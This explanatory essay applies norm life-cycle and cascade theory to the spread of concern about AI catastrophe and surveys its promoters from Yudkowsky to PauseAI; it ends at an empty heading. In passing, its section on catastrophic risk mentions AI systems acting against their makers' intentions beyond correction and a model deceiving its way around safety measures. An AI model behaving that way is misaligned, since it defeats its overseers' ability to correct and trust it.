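# Concern about AI risk as an international norm: who promoted it, whether it tipped, and whether it has been internalized

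## What does the norm life-cycle theory say, and which norms about AI risk could it describe?

The norm life cycle is a political science theory of how standards of behaviour spread between countries. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) set it out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, with evidence from the campaign for women's suffrage and from the laws of war. In their account, a few committed people first persuade some states to accept a new standard. Other states then join, largely because so many already have. Eventually the standard becomes so ordinary that nobody argues about it.

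Concern about AI risk has gone through what looks like the start of this process since the 2010s. The founders of the AI safety movement took the idea of an AI catastrophe seriously when many people still dismissed it as science fiction, according to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025). Governments now hold summits on the subject and companies publish policies about it. That could mean a new norm has taken hold, or that many people hold a belief and few act on it. The life-cycle theory separates three questions: who promoted the idea, whether it reached a point where it spread without them, and whether anyone now follows it as a matter of course. The campaigns against landmines, ozone-destroying chemicals and biological weapons offer comparisons.

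### What a norm is, and how to find one

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a particular kind of actor, such as states, doctors or AI companies. Actors who break it face disapproval or are expected to justify themselves. A norm also has a moral element that a regularity in behaviour lacks. Finnemore and Sikkink borrow a formula from the political scientist James Fearon: good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B and C.

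"Good" here means good according to the people who hold the norm. Slavery rested on a norm in this sense, because slaveholders and many others thought it proper. So we can ask whether concern about AI risk has become a norm without first deciding whether the concern is justified.

Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence in what people say, since people who feel pressure to follow a standard tend to explain themselves when they break it. In their example, the United States kept using landmines in South Korea in the 1990s while a campaign to ban them gathered support, and it explained why it felt compelled to do so. They argue that it would have had nothing to explain if there had been no emerging norm against mines. They deliberately treat the existence of a norm as separate from any change in behaviour, because otherwise the claim that norms change behaviour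 would be true by definition.

This test is somewhat too easy to pass, because governments explain themselves for many reasons, and an excuse may show only that the speaker expects criticism. The test also fails for the strongest norms. When everyone takes a standard for granted, people neither break it nor discuss it, so silence can mean either no norm or a very strong one. Norms also vary in reach and strength. A norm may hold only in Europe, or it may have wide but shallow support, so it is usually better to ask how strong a norm is and who holds it than whether it exists.

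### What catastrophic AI risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or leaves humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. This could happen through misuse, in which people use a capable system for a destructive purpose, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It could also happen through loss of control, in which a system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Specialists call the underlying mismatch of goals misalignment. Extinction is the worst outcome of either route. AI Frontiers describes a version in which autonomous systems grow smarter than humans and wipe them out, deliberately or as a side effect of something else. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* lists more concrete incidents that developers might have to report, including the theft of a model's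 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the failure of safeguards against biological misuse, and deception by a model that gets round safety measures.

### The three stages

Finnemore and Sikkink hold that different people, with different reasons, move a norm along at each stage.

| Stage | Who acts | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working from organizational platforms | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
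| Cascade | States, international organizations, campaign networks | Legitimation, conformity, esteem | Socialization, through praise, censure, sanctions and incentives |
| Internalization | Lawyers, other professions, officials | They take the norm for granted | Law, professional training, repetition and habit |

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organization that works to persuade others to adopt a new norm. The classic example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Until then, commanders could treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that sparing medics and the wounded was compatible with winning. Norm entrepreneurs typically face this kind of difficulty, because a new norm always has to compete with existing norms and interests.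 They have to rename and reinterpret things before others see a problem. Sometimes they deliberately break existing norms. Suffragettes broke windows and refused to pay taxes because they wanted to change the prevailing idea of proper conduct.

Norm entrepreneurs need an organizational platform to work from. Some create one for the purpose, as Dunant did. Others use an existing institution, whose habits then affect the norm. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the benefits. A campaign network facing a powerful state has little ability to coerce it, so the network depends on information and on access to journalists and decision-makers.

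If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, the level of support after which adoption speeds up and no longer depends on domestic pressure. Some states, called critical states, count for more than others because the norm's aim is compromised without their support. For example, a ban on mines would be compromised if the main producers didn't join.

After the tipping point, a norm cascade begins, in which states adopt the norm because others have and because refusing would damage their standing. Finnemore and Sikkink consider contagion too passive a metaphor for this process, because states are actively socialized. Other states praise or censure them, and campaigners monitor them. Finnemore and Sikkink give three motives for yielding to this pressure: legitimation, conformity and esteem. Legitimation matters because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries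 say about it, so a bad reputation abroad can weaken a leader at home. Conformity is the wish to belong. Esteem is leaders' wish to think well of themselves and to have others think well of them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that much of the research on conformity and esteem concerns individuals and is difficult to apply to states.

Internalization is the stage at which people take a norm for granted and follow it without debate. For example, few people now discuss whether women should vote. Much internalization happens through professions, because training teaches values as well as technique. Medical schools teach doctors to put saving lives first, while military training teaches soldiers that some goals are worth the loss of life. When members of these professions staff ministries and agencies, their values enter policy. Repetition also helps, because officials who carry out the same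 procedure together for years may come to trust it and each other without being persuaded to.

### Women's suffrage as a worked example

Women's suffrage is the case with the best numbers. The campaign began with the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, but it became properly international only in 1904, with the International Women's Suffrage Association. Drawing on a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point in 1930. Twenty states had given women the vote in the more than eighty years before then, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty.

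The reasons countries gave women the vote are stronger evidence than the acceleration, since many things spread faster as they become popular. Before 1930 no country did so without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure. The first to adopt women's suffrage were New Zealand, Australia and Finland, not the great powers. The United States and Britain, which had produced some of the original campaigners, followed ten to twenty years later.

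Twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930, which implies about sixty states, yet the adoptions by 1950 add up to sixty-eight. Some of the later adopters were presumably countries that did not exist in 1930. A new state that copies the standard constitution of its day is responding to an international norm, but this is easier than an established state giving up an old practice, which is the kind of change the theory mostly describes.

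### Which norms succeed, and how AI risk measures up

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink list conditions that may help a norm succeed, as hypotheses to test. Four are especially useful for AI.

Clear and specific norms should do better than vague ones. Norms about AI risk are rather vague, though how vague depends on the demand. A developer told "do not build AI that humans may be unable to control" still has to decide what counts as control, how likely failure must be, and who is to judge. "Run these tests before release" is much closer to "do not lay anti-personnel mines", which a soldier can follow without settling such questions.

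Norms that protect innocent or vulnerable people from bodily harm also seem to spread well across cultures, a claim that Finnemore and Sikkink take from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck. They use it to explain why the suffrage campaign succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, did not. It might also explain why norms against smoking grew stronger once the public learned that smoke harms bystanders. Preventing human extinction fits this description at least as well as any other aim, but the AI campaign has to rely on forecasts, whereas the landmine campaign could show photographs of the injured. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages built on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilization. Among the barriers it lists are that people avoid thinking about death, understand exponential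 growth poorly, and find nothing in the story that they can relate to themselves.

Keck and Sikkink add that the harm matters most when the causal chain is short. A landmine, for example, explodes when somebody steps on it. Loss of control over AI involves many steps, several of which nobody has yet seen at full scale. Misuse has a shorter chain, in which a person asks an AI system for help with a weapon, the system provides it, and people die. If the hypothesis is right, campaigners should find it easier to build a norm around misuse than around loss of control, even if they consider loss of control the greater danger.

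The last condition is that a new norm fits with existing ones. Campaigners against female genital mutilation made little progress while it was usually called "female circumcision", because male circumcision is respected in many places. They made more progress once they changed the name and linked the issue to violence against women. Some proposed AI norms also resemble established ones. GCSP points out that a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious AI incidents would match protocols in aviation, nuclear power and public health. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a similar comparison, noting that advanced AI is widely regarded as high-risk but faces less oversight than other high-risk sectors. These comparisons help the case for testing and reporting more than the case for stopping development, because a halt conflicts with the ordinary expectation that companies may build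 things until somebody shows them to be harmful.

AI risk meets these criteria only in part, and it is unclear how much that matters. Finnemore and Sikkink cite a dissenter, Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons. He argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that remain legal, so the nature of the harm cannot account for the prohibition. On that view, AI risk's weak causal chain is not a great obstacle, and more depends on the connections that campaigners build.

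Time may be the more serious problem. Finnemore and Sikkink suspected that norms were spreading faster by the late twentieth century, and gave the example of the norm on violence against women, which went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years. Even that pace may be too slow for AI, which Baronchelli (2023) observes in *Shaping New Norms for AI* changes much faster than norms usually form.

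### From a belief to three norms

"Concern about AI risk", treated so far as a single thing, is a belief with several possible norms attached. In a 2017 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, Martha Finnemore separates norms from principles, which she describes, in Stephen Krasner's phrase, as "statements of fact, causation, or rectitude". "Advanced AI could cause human extinction" is a statement of causation and doesn't specify who should do what. A person can accept it and then found an AI company, campaign against AI companies, or do nothing.

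A principle becomes a norm when it specifies who must do what and the relevant group shares that expectation. In Finnemore's example, the United States had complained about commercial cyber-espionage, but a norm against it began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 members signed on. She also explains that diplomats often prefer principles because they can be vague about obligations, whereas a norm lets people check who has met theirs. "AI should be safe" is easy to sign because it gives no one a specific obligation that they could fail to meet.

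Three norms can follow from the belief. The names below are working labels for this comparison and not established terms.

The acknowledgement norm holds that responsible experts and officials should treat catastrophic AI risk as a serious subject. Laughing the subject off breaks the norm. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reports that at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than twenty nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from the misuse or misalignment of advanced systems.

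The precaution norm holds that developers should test advanced models for dangerous abilities and publish and follow safety rules. The Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the same summit, also addresses this. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* lists among the declaration's main principles a call for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to commit to safety testing.

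The restraint norm is much more demanding. Under it, nobody should build AI that humans may be unable to control until it is shown to be safe, even if that means slowing down. Some of the treaty proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews fit this norm.

These norms will probably not spread together, because some are harder to follow than others. Acknowledging a risk takes only a speech. Precaution takes money and some delay, and restraint could mean that a company gives up a product or a state loses its lead over a rival. An official can sincerely accept the acknowledgement norm and reject the restraint norm without contradiction. So a claim that "concern about AI has cascaded" could be true of acknowledgement but false of restraint.

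The landmine test applies to each norm separately. If a company says it must build a system it considers dangerous because a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, it is justifying a breach of the restraint norm, as the United States did in Korea with the landmine norm. By Finnemore and Sikkink's standard, this justification counts as a trace of the restraint norm, even though the company is not restraining itself. A separate term, rhetorical adoption, describes endorsing a norm in words without making difficult changes in behaviour. Distinguishing it from genuine adoption requires evidence of what people do when following the norm goes against their interests.

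Another difficulty is that Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about standards for states, while the precaution norm applies mainly to companies. The theory can still apply to companies. Finnemore and Sikkink noted in 1998 that environmental activists sometimes lobby firms directly, as in the campaign over McDonald's packaging, and in 2017 Finnemore treated firms both as promoters of norms about computer security and as possible subjects of them. But the motives in the cascade stage need some adjustment. A company worries about customers, employees and regulators, and it may care less about the good opinion of its peers than the theory assumes states do.

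### Two criticisms of the theory

The life-cycle model has had many critics since 1998. Antje Wiener, a political scientist, has been the strongest critic of its assumption that norms develop in a straight line towards a fixed meaning. In *Enacting meaning in use* (2009), she starts from the observation that norms are contested. People who are supposed to follow a norm often resist it, and they change its meaning by arguing over it. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, add that the model confines entrepreneurs to the early stage and leaves out domestic politics as the cycle proceeds.

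Orchard and Wiener distinguish disputes about whether a norm is valid from disputes about whether it applies to a given case. They also describe another kind, in which both sides believe they share an understanding of the norm until a real case arises. After Cyclone Nargis in 2008, the French foreign minister Bernard Kouchner proposed delivering aid to Myanmar without its government's consent. He invoked the Responsibility to Protect, a doctrine about shielding populations from mass atrocities. The UN's adviser on the doctrine replied that this would misapply it. Two AI developers could likewise both endorse the precaution norm and discover only in a crisis that they mean different things by "dangerous ability".

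Part of this criticism is overstated. Finnemore and Sikkink said in 1998 that completion of the cycle is not inevitable and that new norms emerge on highly contested ground. Their account also has norm entrepreneurs working past the tipping point, since the Red Cross committee went on teaching the rules of war and publicizing violations long after the first Geneva Convention. The criticism that they treat a norm's meaning as fixed is more accurate, because they described conformity with an internalized norm as almost automatic. Finnemore later partly conceded this, writing in 2017 that each new application of a norm refines its meaning, and that even the long-settled norm against taking territory by force may be changing after Russia's annexation of Crimea.

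Others have tried to revise the model. García Iommi's *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019) uses the ban on torture to argue that people have internalized a norm when they recognize it as valid, even if they still violate it or argue about it. It also adds a fourth stage, regression, for norms that lapse or give way to others. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence's *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025) takes the criticism seriously but keeps the concept of a norm, partly because practitioners use it to make sense of what they do. It recommends tracking norms and everyday practices separately, since either can change without the other. That advice is sensible for AI, because a company's published rules may stay the same for years while the way its staff apply them changes.

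The other complaint is that the life cycle says too little about how local actors change norms. In the theory, states mostly accept or refuse a norm that comes from outside. Amitav Acharya, who works on Asian regional politics, showed that local actors commonly adapt the norm to fit their existing beliefs and institutions, a process he called localization. Bernstein and colleagues cite a later case, in which regional organizations in Southeast Asia and West Africa both adopted the norm of "people-oriented governance" but put it into practice in different ways.

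Finnemore and Sikkink partly answer this by writing that international norms always work through a filter of domestic structures and norms, which produces important variations in how countries interpret and obey them. But they also expected domestic influence to fade once a norm had settled into international institutions, and the research on localization gives little support for that. If "AI safety" means preventing human extinction to one government and keeping harmful content off the internet to another, a list of signatories will overstate how many states have adopted the same norm.

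### How much research applies the theory to AI risk

Norms researchers appear to have published very little on AI. *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations*, edited by Gholiagha, Orchard and Wiener, has 55 chapters on the state of the field. Three deal with climate and two with global health, but none has AI in its title. Titles are weak evidence, since a chapter on another subject may discuss AI in passing. But the handbook came out in December 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit, so timing does not explain the omission.

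Researchers have written more on neighbouring subjects. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) counts seven international initiatives on governing military AI. In *The Stories We Govern By*, which is closer to this topic, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare people who warn of existential risk with accelerationists, who want AI freed from restraints, and with critics who stress its current harms. However, their tools come from science and technology studies and concern shared visions of the future more than the adoption of rules.

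Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) make the clearest call for a study of this kind in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, where they name norm entrepreneurship in AI governance as a subject for research. The early findings they could cite were about civil society groups that promoted fundamental rights in European AI policy, a different cause from AI risk, with different promoters. They also expected that theories of norms might need some adjustment to fit AI, because informal networks of computer programmers, influential because of their expertise, had already helped set norms for several AI technologies.

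## What makes a norm tip, and how does that differ from a spreading belief?

Finnemore and Sikkink offer two hypotheses about when a norm tips, and call both tentative. The first is that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. The second is that it also matters which states adopt it, because a cascade needs the support of at least some critical states. They concede that nobody had yet explained why norms tip, or how to tell in advance when and where one will.

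Two cases illustrate the one-third figure, women's suffrage in 1930 and the landmine ban, which about sixty states supported by May 1997. Scholars identified both tipping points in hindsight. Any norm that becomes nearly universal passes through one third on the way, so the figure means little unless something else changes at that point. In the case of suffrage, countries began to adopt it without domestic pressure. A count of governments that endorse a norm about AI would need similar evidence to show that the norm had tipped.

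For norms written into treaties, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the number of ratifications needed for entry into force may serve as a rough measure of critical mass. But negotiators choose that number for their own reasons. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes these minimum participation rules as a way to deal with uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate, which is different from estimating where a norm will tip.

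The hypothesis about critical states is more plausible but harder to test. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a state can be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela, and that a norm can cascade without every critical state. *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (Grabmeier 2019) reports some evidence that single states matter. In the study it describes, one country's ratification influenced others well beyond its close allies, and possibly even its rivals. Petrova, however, argues from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that a norm can take off *because* great powers oppose it. Such opposition is less likely to help a norm of restraint in AI, which would fail in its aim if the states that host the leading developers stayed out.

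### How a cascade starts and stops

Sociologists had worked out a possible mechanism twenty years earlier. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people have already chosen. His main example is a riot, which is safer to join when it is large because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must join before they do. An instigator has a threshold of 0% and will riot alone, while a cautious citizen might wait for 90%.

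Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. If 60% have joined by now, then in the next period the rioters will be everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. In general:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached is already rioting.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter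 remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The model also gives "tipping point" an exact meaning. Suppose a fifth of states would ban a weapon whatever the others did, and the rest would do so only once half of all states had. Without a campaign, adoption stops at a fifth. If campaigners persuade another three tenths of states, one at a time, adoption reaches half and the remaining states join without further persuasion. The tipping point in this example is one half, but it would be a quarter if the waiting states had thresholds of a quarter. The mechanism itself gives no reason to expect tipping at one third, so if norms do tend to tip there, it must be because of the particular thresholds that states have.

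Critical states fit into the model too, because Granovetter lets people give more weight to some of those around them. A man with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 out of 100 people rioting stays out. But if he has 20 friends among them, 15 of whom are rioting, and counts each friend twice, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. A state that gives more weight to what its allies or main rival do could likewise tip well before or well after the raw count reaches its threshold.

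Small differences can matter in less artificial crowds as well. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. As the spread widened, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100, though the average person was no keener to riot. It is therefore risky to infer how many people supported a campaign from whether it stalled or succeeded. Real crowds may be more predictable than this, because Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to small differences in thresholds. For example, in the crowd that stopped at one rioter, the chain would restart if one person with a threshold of 2 joined on a whim.

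Threshold models have done well in the laboratory. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, set up small societies in which people's preferences gradually moved away from an existing norm, but anyone who deviated from it was penalised. In 96% of the societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. However, the experimenters controlled the incentives, whereas researchers outside the laboratory seldom know anyone's threshold. In the threshold model in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a norm, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on a population's social preferences and the cost of adopting the behaviour.

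A threshold also differs from a norm because it describes what a person will do, not what he thinks is right. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think it right to break the law and did not particularly want to, but none could admit this without losing status, so they stole cars together. An observer who counted thefts would conclude that the boys approved of stealing. Similarly, the fact that many governments have signed a declaration on AI shows that their thresholds for signing were low enough, but not what they think they ought to do.

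### The 25 per cent experiment

Many people cite 25% as the share of a population that can overturn a social convention. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), an online experiment with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used the same alternative name, whatever anyone else did.

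In the five groups where these confederates made up 15% to 21% of the group, they failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 35%, most of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

This is good evidence that tipping points exist, because the experimenters varied the size of the minority directly, which nobody can do with historical cases. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is 25%. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value, and in their model the required minority grows with the number of past interactions people remember. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates of the critical mass from 3.5% to 40%. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues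 (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found in a model that the critical mass can be very small when people are slow to change their views, and that it depends in a complicated way on the size of the groups they meet in.

The figure also measures something different from Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold. Centola and colleagues counted only people who would never give in, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink count every adopter, including states that joined reluctantly and might leave.

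States differ from the players in more basic ways. The players earned money only by matching, so they had no stake in which name won. A state that gives up a weapon bears the loss whether or not other states follow. Centola and colleagues considered a mild version of this problem by giving simulated players a bias towards the old convention, and the minority needed to be only slightly larger to overturn it. But a military or commercial loss is a much bigger obstacle than fondness for an old name. Even among language models playing a similar naming game, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that it took a larger committed minority to overturn a name the models tended to favour.

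The players also had equal influence, met at random and did not know how many others there were. Governments know who has signed a treaty and care about some signatories much more than others. The experiment may apply to some AI norms better than to others. A common format for reporting AI incidents could spread rather like a name, because everyone gains from using the same one. The restraint norm is very different, because a developer who slows down alone may fall behind.

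### Hidden opinions

In the cases described so far, people changed what they did because others did. They may also have held the new opinion all along and kept quiet about it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. His *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which he would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference he expresses openly. When deciding what to say, people weigh the rewards and punishments for a public position against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. People who hate a government may therefore speak out sooner than those who only mildly dislike it, who will stay silent until the opposition looks strong.

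This produces a cascade like Granovetter's, except that a change in private opinion can move the tipping point without changing public opinion. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government, but if people came to believe that more than 20% backed the opposition, support for it would grow until it was unanimous. When Kuran shifts private opinion so that a fifth of the population completely favours the opposition, the tipping point falls to 15%, but everyone still publicly supports the government. A change in private opinion can prepare a revolution, but something else has to set it off, such as an event that changes how strong people think the opposition is. Public opinion can then reverse within weeks while private opinion barely changes.

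Kuran used this to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's own aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

A quick change in the public mood about AI risk has at least two possible explanations. Researchers may have worried privately for years, kept quiet for fear of ridicule, and spoken up once others had. Or researchers with no strong opinion may have begun to express concern once it became respectable. Signed statements would look the same in both cases. In the VoxEU column *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni's team acknowledges the general problem that it is hard to know at any given time whether a norm reflects what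 people actually think.

### When a belief cascades

A belief can also cascade without any norm. In an information cascade, people with little evidence of their own adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) give an example in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. Ames seems to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but defers to Ames. Cotton would have dismissed the idea, but takes it seriously because both Ames and Barr believe it. Douglas then accepts it without further thought. Kuran and Sunstein stress that all four behave reasonably, since studying a dump is expensive and neighbours often know something. But Douglas adds no evidence to what Ames had, so the consensus may be fragile, and a small piece of news can reverse it.

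An availability cascade also involves memory and reputation. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, so a claim seems more plausible the more often they hear it. Kuran and Sunstein note that one person repeating a claim can have some of the effect of a second person agreeing with it. Suppose Cotton privately thinks the dump is safe but says otherwise to avoid seeming callous. Douglas then hears only people who sound alarmed, and becomes sincerely alarmed. An official may exaggerate her worry to protect herself in case the public later decides the danger was real. "Availability entrepreneurs" try to start such cascades, for selfish or unselfish reasons.

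A norm cascade spreads a standard of conduct, and people join because they would lose standing if they breached it. This makes it much like the reputational part of an availability cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink took the term "norm cascade" from Sunstein. In practice, people in an availability cascade only have to express alarm, while a norm may require them to stop selling something. This difference almost disappears for the acknowledgement norm, because treating AI risk as a serious subject consists mostly of talking about it. The precaution and restraint norms require conduct, so they are easier to tell apart from a fashionable belief.

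None of these cascades shows whether the claim behind it is true. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the concept the most important idea he has come across in twenty years, and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark about politicians who frighten the public with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein, who are less one-sided, think availability campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they describe how the same pressures can lead a society to dismiss a grave risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, discusses the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic and points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. People used to dismiss AI catastrophe as science fiction, and that could have been an information cascade too,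 if most of them had not looked into it.

### Data that could tell them apart

The definitions imply different patterns in the evidence, although real cases will often mix them.

| Data | Norm cascade | Information cascade | Availability cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous surveys compared with signed statements | Public support can exceed private belief | Private and public belief rise together | Both rise, often with more alarm in public |
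| What holdouts say | They justify or excuse their conduct | They openly disagree about the facts | They hide or soften their doubts |
| People with good evidence of their own | They comply along with their peers | They change their minds least | They may doubt privately and agree publicly |
| Timing | Adoption follows adoption by peers | Belief follows other people's stated beliefs | Concern follows vivid events and press coverage |
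| Costly behaviour | It changes if breaches bring a real penalty | It changes where the belief gives people a reason to act | It may lag well behind the talk |

Evidence about when people acted is the easiest kind to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Granovetter suggested estimating each person's threshold from the number of people who acted before them. David Dozier tried this with the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. His predictions were often very accurate when background characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. But some of those characteristics could not have been measured beforehand, so the test was partly circular.

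The method also fails when people respond to the same outside event instead of to each other. In Max Weber's example, people on a street all open their umbrellas at once because it has started to rain. If hundreds of AI researchers sign a warning in the week after a startling new model appears, they may be copying one another, or each may be reacting to the model.

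## Who promoted concern about AI risk, and how did they frame it?

People warned that machines might escape human control before any organization was devoted to preventing it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" came nearer as machines grew more capable. Wiener had no organization to promote the idea, and nobody built one for another forty years.

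Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to enter the field. His readers gathered on online forums, above all LessWrong. Yudkowsky wanted a small number of talented people to work out how to make a superhuman AI safe before anyone built one. He asked little of the public, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a community that deliberately avoided publicity, partly for fear that it would start a race to build superhuman AI.

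Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, popularized the "paperclip maximizer" in 2003, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal so thoroughly that it destroys everything else. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and brought the worry to a general audience. Transformer notes that the book also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, an AI developer, whereas warnings from norm entrepreneurs don't usually lead people to build what they were warned about.

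Bostrom mainly asked experts to take the problem seriously and work on it, which is the acknowledgement norm. Most academics didn't, and David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently they dismissed the field as "very fringe". Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss because he had co-written the standard AI textbook. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and he asked his colleagues to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and defer to them, instead of machines that pursue a fixed goal.

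### The meetings of 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, brought these people together with mainstream researchers at a private meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The resulting open letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction, so researchers who did not take Yudkowsky seriously could sign it without embarrassment. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

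A second meeting took place in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. The venue linked the new norm to an admired older one. Participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. One was that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, which supports the acknowledgement norm. Another was that systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures, an early and vague form of the precaution norm. A third was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. None of the principles required anyone to stop developing AI, and such a principle was unlikely to reach 90% support with AI companies taking part.

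### From acknowledgement to a ban

The demands grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind modern AI, and they had a standing that earlier promoters lacked. In the threshold model, others would count each of them as several people. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, he, Bengio and others asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which gave the precaution norm a specific spending target.

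The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, asked for much less. In a one-sentence statement in 2023, it called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was kept short to overcome this. In Kuran's terms, the organizers thought experts were hiding their private opinions and tried to make it easier to express them.

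ControlAI, a campaign group, uses that acknowledgement to argue for restraint. Its *Superintelligent AI* opens by claiming that top experts rank the risk with nuclear war, then demands a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI. The demand doesn't follow from the claim, since the heads of several AI companies signed the 2023 statement without agreeing to close their companies.

PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, makes a similar demand through street protests. Its largest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. According to Transformer, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a related march in San Francisco the next month, where they asked company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else did too. This is a conditional form of the restraint norm, worded on the assumption that no company will stop alone.

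AI campaigners have been much more cautious than the suffragettes. In April 2026, a man who had posted on PauseAI's public chat server was arrested for throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Earlier, recorded remarks about burning down the labs had led the Center for AI Safety to part with its director of public engagement two weeks after hiring him.

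Even the people who once avoided publicity now seek it. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices in February 2026. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argues for seeking publicity. He says that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat the issue as very important, and that politicians would act if the public did.

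### Money, training and jobs

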